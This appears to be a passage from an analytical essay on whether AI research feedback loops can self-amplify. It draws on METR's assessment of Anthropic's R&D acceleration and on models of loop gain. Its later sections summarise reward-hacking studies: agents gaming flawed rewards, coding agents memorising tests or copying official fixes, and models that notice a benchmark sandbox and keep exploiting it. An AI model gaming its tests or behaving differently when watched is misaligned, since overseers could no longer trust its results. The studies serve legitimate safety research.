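The least certain input is how much AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence that corresponds directly to it, so they relied on staff surveys. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's staff survey was weak evidence. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

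Counts of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they measure only part of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Kwa says that others at METR disagree, and that the mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

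Comparing the research decisions of models and people is a more direct test. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic did this and found that Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, whereas its 2025 models had been level with them. This suggests that AI's help is spreading beyond writing code, but it doesn't give the percentage per ECI point required for the formula.

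### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev arrives at nearly the same condition from stability theory. His recursive reproduction number is

R = χa / σ

The feedback strength a is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of capability would bring if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that rise that gets through the development pipeline. Code that fails evaluation, experiments that never get compute and changes stuck in a review queue all lower χ. The hardening rate σ is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of capability as the easier improvements run out. The net proportional change in productivity per unit of capability is therefore χa − σ, and capability gains amplify themselves when it is positive.

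If Burtsev's unit of capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, then σ equals 1 − s, χa equals p·q, and his number R equals G in the previous formula. R does not include baseline spending. In his basic model, doubling the staff or the compute speeds up both the feedback and the hardening, so progress is faster but R stays the same.

The delay τ, the time before an improvement comes back as better research, limits how quickly amplification can show itself. However fast the research between two models, a small gain can't grow faster than at the rate

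ln(R) / τ

For illustration, suppose the delay is six months. With R = 2, a gain could double every six months. With R = 1.06, it would need at least 12 cycles to double, or about six years. A loop with R just above one would look much like ordinary progress for years.

Burtsev's scenarios set today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at x = 1, with σ = 2/(1 − x). Research therefore gets harder slowly at first, then without limit as x approaches 1. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, peaks near 1.06, and then falls back below 1.

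The starting value implies that half of the feedback survives (χ = 0.5), since 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. With a = 3 and σ rising, R can increase only if χ increases. If the peak came at x = 0.2, for example, σ would be 2.5 and χ would have to be about 0.88. Even with a perfect pipeline (χ = 1), R would be 1.5·(1 − x), which falls below one once x passes one third. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence at x = 0.5 in his scenarios, so in this case self-amplification would end before that point. A new research paradigm could move the limit further away and start another period of self-amplification.

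Nobody has measured a, χ or σ. Burtsev chose their values to compare mechanisms and says that the scenarios are not forecasts. The scenarios show that the gain of a research loop can rise above one and then fall back below it, which is saturation, but they don't show whether the gain in AI research will do either.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the actual pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the data covered released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and that METR interviewed about 15 employees.

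The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

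METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. AI probably mattered less in late 2025, when other factors were also at work. Most of the help comes from models that assist people rather than work alone.

Lorica also reports METR's sensitivity tests, in which the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would tend to exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

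METR gives further reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any acceleration measured against that period look larger. The estimate could instead be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, but METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

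Progress can also speed up because developers find a better method. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change like that makes benchmark scores rise faster without any gain in the research loop. METR's attribution to AI is meant to separate the two causes, but outsiders can't check how, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

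In a response printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement.

Anthropic was more cautious in its public report than in its private one. In August it said publicly that AI made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called an overall factor above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding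 that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

### What a doubled pace implies

A doubled pace is roughly what a stable loop would produce. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if the elasticities are constant and growth has settled down, capability grows at

(growth from outside inputs) / (1 − G)

The outside inputs here include staff, experimental compute and training compute. If AI contributed nothing to research before October 2025, a settled speed-up of 1.9 times gives G = 0.47, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of 0.33 to 0.64. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and G is about 0.42. These conversions are illustrative, but they are close to the 0.56 from the staff survey.

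No settled speed-up, however large, implies a gain above one, because a loop with such a gain never settles. Anthropic's pace may not have settled, though, and a single year can't decide the matter. The table applies the recursion d(t+1) = G·d(t) + e, with d as the improvement in each round. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

| Round | Improvement at G = 0.6 | Improvement at G = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
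| 1 | 1.00e | 1.00e |
| 2 | 1.60e | 2.10e |
| 3 | 1.96e | 3.31e |
| 4 | 2.18e | 4.64e |
| 5 | 2.31e | 6.11e |
| Limit | 2.50e | None |

Both loops double the pace early on. The stable one takes one round longer to do so and then levels off, while the other goes on to triple and quadruple it. If growth in outside inputs is held constant, the change in pace after the doubling distinguishes the two loops. Burtsev likewise calls rapid growth neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop amplifies itself.

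Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" by speed rather than by loop gain. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. A company could meet this threshold with a loop gain of 0.5. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon do so, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks it already has.

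### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Diminishing returns make a faster pace of progress harder to sustain than to reach. As an illustration, if the return to research is one, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year requires research effort to triple every year, and improving it ninefold a year would require effort to grow ninefold. Human staff can't grow that fast, so AI would have to supply an extra factor of three each year just to sustain the new pace.

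The loop can weaken further if research needs inputs that can't replace each other. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project finishes only 1.8 times sooner, and speeding up that half even more can never make the project more than twice as fast. If researchers could partly substitute ideas for experiments, the same tenfold gain would raise research effort 3.2 times in a common economic model with equal weight on labour and compute. It is unclear which description fits AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure how well labour and experimental compute substitute for each other, but its findings were inconclusive.

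Experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Almost all the rest went to experiments in a broad sense, meaning training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Algorithmic progress may depend on larger training runs. One study found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in larger runs, a company whose compute stopped growing would see its capability stall even if its AI systems kept finding better algorithms. The same pattern could arise because researchers look for algorithms that suit the compute they expect to have, in which case they might make faster progress with fixed compute than the pattern suggests.

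Data could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to be a one-time gain, but AI systems could help build the practice environments used in later training. The supply of that kind of data might then grow with capability instead of limiting it.

A bottleneck may also appear inside the algorithms. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as a result. If two necessary processes each take half the compute, making one of them far more efficient can at most halve the total. The gain might exceed one while the easy part improves, then fall back below one when the other part takes up most of the compute. Progress is likely to come first on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and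 with little compute, such as making a model run faster, and later on new architectures.

Money can relax some of these limits. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, and these raise capability further. Cunningham and colleagues find their condition easier to meet when they include such economic loops, but they expect these loops to run more slowly than the loop through algorithms. Outside investment still pays for most of the laboratories' spending. Limited power supplies and local opposition to data centres could slow the economic loops. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

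METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR lacks confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Without that analysis, the published finding is an expert opinion.

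### Five to ten times too weak, or a year away

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues report a gap of only about 1.7 times (9% versus 15%). But they deliberately used a speed-up that they thought was too high, and even this fell short, so 1.7 is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

With a more modest speed-up, their formula gives a gap like Naam's. A shortfall of five to ten times implies that research effort has grown only 1.3 to 1.6 times since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than four times. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The figure also shrinks if labour counts as half of research effort, because a fourfold gain in labour then only doubles total effort. The disagreement is largely about how much AI has helped so far, and METR's finding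 of a doubled pace is hard to reconcile with the lower of these estimates, at least at Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback cited earlier, describes self-improvement as lossy, which in Burtsev's terms means χ is below one. That is surely true of any real laboratory, but losses alone don't keep a loop stable. If only half the feedback survives and a is three times σ, R is still 1.5.

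Cotra takes the fast view. She reasons backwards from the doubled pace to the help that researchers must be getting:

- Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the two contributed equally before, and compute growth has not changed, algorithms must now improve about three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times.
- Labour is only one input to research, alongside compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have become more productive by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
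- Faster progress has also used up easy ideas faster, so today's requirement is higher still, perhaps ten times.

She compares this with informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model gave them a speed-up of about 12 times. METR regards those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Her estimate depends on the equal weights, not on the polls. If experiments are the tighter constraint, the required speed-up in labour is larger and might be impossible to reach.

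If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Recent forecasts have underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is a reason to take the extrapolation seriously, but nobody has measured the compounding. If labour is half of research effort, Cotra's tenfold speed-up multiplies effort by about 3.2. On the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, this would give an average G of about 0.47 if Anthropic's internal models were no better than Opus 4.8, which is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better internal models would lower G, because the same gain would be spread over more points.

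An average over nearly two years can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think that the value of each extra point has been increasing, and the polls point the same way. Staff reported about twice the speed-up with the newest internal model that they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those answers measured labour correctly, and labour is half of research effort, the latest step would pass the 15% threshold only if the newest model were less than about 2.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. With all research effort speeding up as much as the staff did, five points would be enough. (Both figures are illustrative.)

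The size of that step is not public. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. Outsiders could estimate the recent gain, rather than the average, if they had benchmark scores for successive internal models and a controlled measurement of how much each one added to research output.

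## Whether loop gain can cross one at a sharp capability level

If each extra point of capability now adds more to research than it used to, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, the gain of the research loop is rising and could pass one at some threshold level of capability. The idea of a threshold combines three claims: that G rises with capability, that it passes one, and that it does so within a narrow range. Each needs its own evidence, because a gain could also level off at 0.9, or creep past one over a dozen generations of models. (The toy numbers in this section are illustrative.)

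### A smooth rise and an abrupt result

On the Millennium Bridge, each extra walker cancelled a little more damping, so the gain rose smoothly with the crowd, but the sway jumped. This follows from the recursion, in which a disturbance settles at e/(1−G) when the loop gain G is below one. The same increase in G therefore has a much larger effect when G is close to one. Raising G from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the settled size from 2e to 2.5e, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 increases it from about 9e to 100e.

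But a disturbance takes time to reach its settled size. A deck that swings about once a second completes about 60 rounds for each minute the crowd stays the same. A round of AI development takes months, and the next model is usually more capable, so the gain may change long before the loop settles. The table shows how a disturbance of initial size e changes when the gain starts at 0.70 and rises by 0.05 each round.

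| Gain in this round | Size at which a fixed gain would settle | Size actually reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5e | 2.8e |
| 0.90 | 10e | 4.1e |
| 0.95 | 20e | 4.9e |
| 1.00 | None | 5.9e |
| 1.05 | None | 7.1e |
| 1.10 | None | 8.9e |

The disturbance grows by 20% in the round before the gain reaches one, 21% in the round when it does, and 22% in the round after. A developer plotting its size would see nothing unusual at the crossing.

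Burtsev reaches a similar result for the research loop. When his reproduction number R is close to one, a small lead in capability grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the current speed of progress, and σ and τ are again the hardening rate and the delay. The product vσ is the rate at which the lead would fade without feedback. The lead's growth rate rises smoothly from negative to positive as R increases, crossing zero at R = 1. With vσ = 1 per year and a delay of six months, a lead shrinks by about 1.3% a year at R = 0.98 and grows by about 1.3% a year at R = 1.02, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect.

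The crossing also doesn't have to happen at any particular capability level. Burtsev's peak R of 1.06 assumes that about 88% of AI's potential help gets through the laboratory's pipeline. A laboratory with the same model that lets through only 70% has R = 0.84.

Burtsev assumed that the share of surviving help follows an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 10, which lifts R above one between capabilities of about 0.11 and 0.30. At a steepness of 5, R peaks at 0.88 and stays below one, while at 20 it peaks at 1.22. No measurement constrains the steepness, so his scenarios can't show whether a real crossing would be sharp.

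### Abrupt reward hacking in small agents

Experiments in which agents had a flawed goal give better evidence for sharp changes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, each close to the real objective, and varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

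In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the real aim was short journeys. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the average journey got longer because the people on the ramp never left it.

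For five of the nine rewards, true performance fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some size, as the agents changed strategy. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, by analogy with sudden changes in physics. For the other four rewards, true performance did not fall as the networks grew. In Riverraid, for example, agents rewarded for surviving with as few shots as possible also scored more points as their networks grew.

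These results show that a smooth increase in size can produce a sudden change in how an agent exploits a flaw. The agents were tiny by current standards. One that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units. Each agent trained once against a fixed reward and had no successor, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about G. In a training loop, a new exploit would first appear as a jump in e, the error that each round adds. G would jump only if the next model also inherited the exploit more readily.

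### Tests on current language models

Results on language models mostly show gradual trends, and several point downwards. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not the tests that combined features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap includes both honest failures to connect features and cheats, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

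*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, with 11.9% remaining at 32 billion parameters in the best setting. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing. *EvilGenie* (2025) raises this possibility after finding that hacking fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) supports it. Nearly every frontier coding model tested attempted to hack the reward, some by retrieving the official fix from a project's version history. Attempts were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to make them on harder ones.

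*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. It studied small models that solved problems honestly for a while and then went back to cheating. When the researchers made the problems easier, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini never went back, though a weaker Llama model still did. When they limited how many honest successes counted towards training, both models returned to cheating sooner. The switch therefore depended on how much reward the models got for honest work, which depends on their ability relative to the task. If developers keep giving better models harder tasks, there may be no capability level at which the switch is permanent.

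*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the result that most resembles a threshold. They trained coding models on a test program with three known loopholes. The share of answers that passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. They call this pattern "threshold-like". But the share rose by about 60 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two models and about 56 between the last two. Three points that lie almost on a straight line on a log scale can't establish a threshold. Their result also runs opposite to the downward trends, probably because the loopholes in their training were deliberately easy to find.

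### Sudden abilities and the choice of measure

The wider debate about sudden changes began with abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they found that sharp jumps in accuracy or exact match became smooth curves under measures such as the probability assigned to each token.

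Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The model improves gradually on each token, but its ability seems to appear suddenly if only fully correct answers get credit.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes the smooth measures because a model can give the right option on a multiple-choice question more probability without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the same researchers concluded that abilities appear when the training loss passes a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities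 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, stays discontinuous under the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues preferred.

The replies show that the choice of measure doesn't explain every jump, but not that jumps are common. A tipping point in the loss is also partly predictable, because the loss falls smoothly with scale. For a training loop, the relevant measure is whatever the next round receives. If the successor trains only on programs that work, marking whole programs right or wrong is appropriate, and a gradual gain per token can produce a fast rise in useful contributions. If the successor trains on all the text, the error per token matters more, and the jump may be an artefact of the measure.

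### The introspection threshold

Burtsev's boundary concerns the whole research system, but Zhang and colleagues propose one inside the model. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that a machine below some critical size can only build machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that size can build ones as complex as itself or more so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for AI is introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change.

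They prove two results about idealised programs. A program that contains a working part, a full description of that part and an interpreter for the description can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. Conversely, a self-contained program that can modify itself completely in a chosen direction must have this structure. From these results they conjecture that systems degrade below a critical level of self-modelling and keep improving at or above it.

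The proofs concern which programs a system can reach, but a system that can reach every program may still be unable to recognise the better ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance, which also depends on how the system evaluates its changes. They call the critical level an informal claim and don't intend their survey of existing models to test it. The survey found only partial self-knowledge in those models, such as some ability to predict their own competence.

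Zhang and colleagues assume that the threshold applies to language models but do not show it. The threshold is sharp by definition, because a program either has the required structure or lacks it. G could exceed one without complete introspection, since people in the loop can supply the evaluation. A fully introspective system could still have a gain below one, as could a fully automated laboratory.

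### Loops that cross together

Another way for a crossing to come as a surprise is for several stable loops to feed each other. Suppose two loops each have a gain of 0.7, and each also passes 0.4 of its disturbance to the other in every round:

x(t+1) = 0.7·x(t) + 0.4·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + 0.7·y(t)

Adding the equations shows that the total, x + y, grows by a factor of 1.1 a round, so the pair amplifies disturbances that either loop would damp alone. Subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.3. If a disturbance of 1 starts in x, x falls to 0.70 and then 0.65, while y rises to 0.40 and then 0.56. Both then grow, and x is back above 1 in the eighth round. Someone who watched only x for the first two rounds would wrongly conclude that the disturbance was dying out.

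Mathematicians call the combined gain the spectral radius of the table that lists what each loop passes to itself and to the others. After enough rounds, a disturbance settles into a fixed mixture across the loops, which is then multiplied by the spectral radius each round. For two loops whose own gains are below one, the combined gain exceeds one when the product of the two transfers is greater than the product of the two margins below one. Here the transfers multiply to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the margins to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the combined gain is above one. Two loops with gains of 0.9 would need to pass only a little over 0.1 each way to exceed one. If the transfer goes in one direction only, the product is zero and the pair stays stable, although the receiving loop settles at a higher level.

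Burtsev models laboratories that learn from each other's results. In his example of global competition, every bloc has a reproduction number below one, but transfers between blocs raise the combined number to about 1.15. He compares global competition with closed laboratories that share little and an open ecosystem that shares a lot. The interval between his markers for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence is 6.1 years for the closed laboratories, 4.5 for global competition and 2.8 for the open ecosystem, which is the fastest despite having the least research effort. The scenarios also have different delays, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. He chose all the values for illustration, and his proof of the network threshold assumes no delay.

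Cunningham and colleagues' condition for sustained acceleration, s + p·q > 1, extends to any number of loops through the same quantity, because their strengths add. Three loops with strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 sum to 1.1, so together they can sustain acceleration although none could alone. If one link in a loop is close to zero, that loop contributes almost nothing, but the others still work.

The five loops in a training pipeline could be coupled in similar ways. These are inferences from how the loops work and not measurements:

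- A reward model that favours flattery produces flattering text, some of which ends up on the web and in the pretraining data of a later model.
- A teacher passes a trait to a student, and the student then serves as a judge that prefers answers with the same trait.
- Coding agents that have learned to satisfy tests without doing the task write evaluation code for the next model, which makes faults in that model harder to find.
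- Faster research produces more code and data than people can check, which lowers the damping in every loop that depends on human review.

The last of these differs from the others because it changes the gain of another loop instead of adding to a disturbance in it. Research would then improve at the same time as error correction weakened. Even a research loop with a gain well below one could raise the gain of an error loop above one this way.

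### Slowing recovery as a warning

A loop recovers from disturbances more slowly as its gain approaches one, an effect called critical slowing down. At gain G, a disturbance takes ln(0.5)/ln(G) rounds to halve, which is 1 round at G = 0.5, 6.6 at 0.9, 13.5 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. *Noise-robust Contrastive Learning for Critical Transition Detection in Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes critical slowing down as the basis of most proposed early-warning signals for tipping points, and *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists applications to ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) traces the approach to work by Scheffer and colleagues from 2009 onwards.

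An observer can detect slow recovery in two ways without knowing what caused the disturbance. If every round adds random errors with variance V, the variance of the accumulated disturbance settles at V/(1−G²), which is 1.3V at G = 0.5 and about 10V at G = 0.95. The correlation between successive rounds also rises, and in this simple recursion it equals G. In principle, a developer could therefore estimate the gain from a long record of ordinary fluctuations.

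Developers don't have long records, however. An estimate of the gain G from n rounds has a statistical error of roughly √((1−G²)/n). With ten rounds and a true gain of 0.9, the error is about 0.14, which is too large to tell a stable loop from an unstable one. The estimate also assumes that the rounds are alike, and they are not.

The warning also requires G to approach one gradually. If a new ability raises G from 0.5 to 1.2 between two generations, there is never a period of slow recovery. *Entropy Collapse* claims that the abrupt transitions it studies give no such warning, although its proof covers only its own class of models. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) finds that recovery typically slows near simple tipping points, while warning signs vary much more in systems with many interacting parts. A language model is presumably closer to the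 second kind.

Signals from inside a model might help where its behaviour gives no warning. During training, Beigi and colleagues asked their 14-billion-parameter model whether a given program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass while failing the task. The model learned to answer all three well about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that scored high on these questions were hacking 37% of the time twenty steps later. When the researchers switched to a correct reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the scores barely changed. After they restored the flawed reward, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

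This happened within the training of single models, so it does not measure gain between generations. It does show that low rates of bad behaviour can give a false impression of damping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually, and that tests of behaviour at intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. Comparing behaviour with that of a trusted model does not always solve the problem either. When Pan and colleagues tried this on their small agents, each detector performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

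### Planting a disturbance

A developer could plant a known trait or error in a model and follow it, instead of waiting for natural fluctuations. The test needs two chains of models that differ only in the planted trait, because some of the change in each round would have happened anyway. Dividing the difference between the chains in one round by the difference in the round before gives an estimate of G. Repeating the test with larger and smaller traits would show whether the gain depends on the size of the disturbance.

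Measuring over several rounds gives a much more precise estimate of G. Suppose the trait starts 40 percentage points above the control, each measurement has an error of 2 points, and G is 0.9. One round gives G to within about 0.07. If G stays constant, the trait is still about 14 points above the control after ten rounds, and the tenth root of the ratio of the final gap to the starting gap gives G to within about 0.014.

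Vo and colleagues' owl experiment and Roe and colleagues' work with planted traits were tests of this kind. But the owl chains all used one base model, so they show the gain at only one capability level. To find out whether a crossing is near, and how sharp it would be, developers would have to repeat the same chain at several capability levels and see how G changes.

Even then, the extrapolation would be fragile. Suppose tests on three successive generations give gains of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.92, each with an error of up to 0.05. If the measured trend continued in a straight line, G would pass one in the second generation after the last. But the true values might be 0.75, 0.86 and 0.97, which would put the crossing in the next generation, or 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, which would put it 13 generations away. All of these projections assume a straight line, and that assumption would not hold if there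 were a sharp threshold.

Arup had an easier problem because it could add walkers a few at a time, and the bridge didn't change between tests. The equivalent of adding a walker is training a slightly more capable model, which is expensive, and each round after that takes weeks or months. Small models are cheaper to test, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that trends fitted to them offer limited insight into larger ones. The loops would also have to be tested together, because testing only one loop in the earlier example would give a gain of 0.7 and miss the combined gain of 1.1.

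Models can also react to being tested. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that some models realised they were in a sandboxed benchmark and kept exploiting it. If a model behaved differently in a test chain than in the real pipeline, the measured gain would be wrong. Planting a dangerous trait in a highly capable model also creates the hazard that the test is meant to measure, so developers would probably use harmless traits and have to assume that dangerous ones spread at a similar rate.

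Measuring the parts of the gain separately would take less work, as Arup did when it measured the force per walker and then calculated the critical crowd. In the formula G = a(1−s), a developer could measure a, how much one round of training magnifies a planted error, and s, the share of that error the checks remove. Both measurements need only one round, so developers could repeat them for every new model before its output goes into the next training set. The calculation would still miss any coupling that nobody thought to include.
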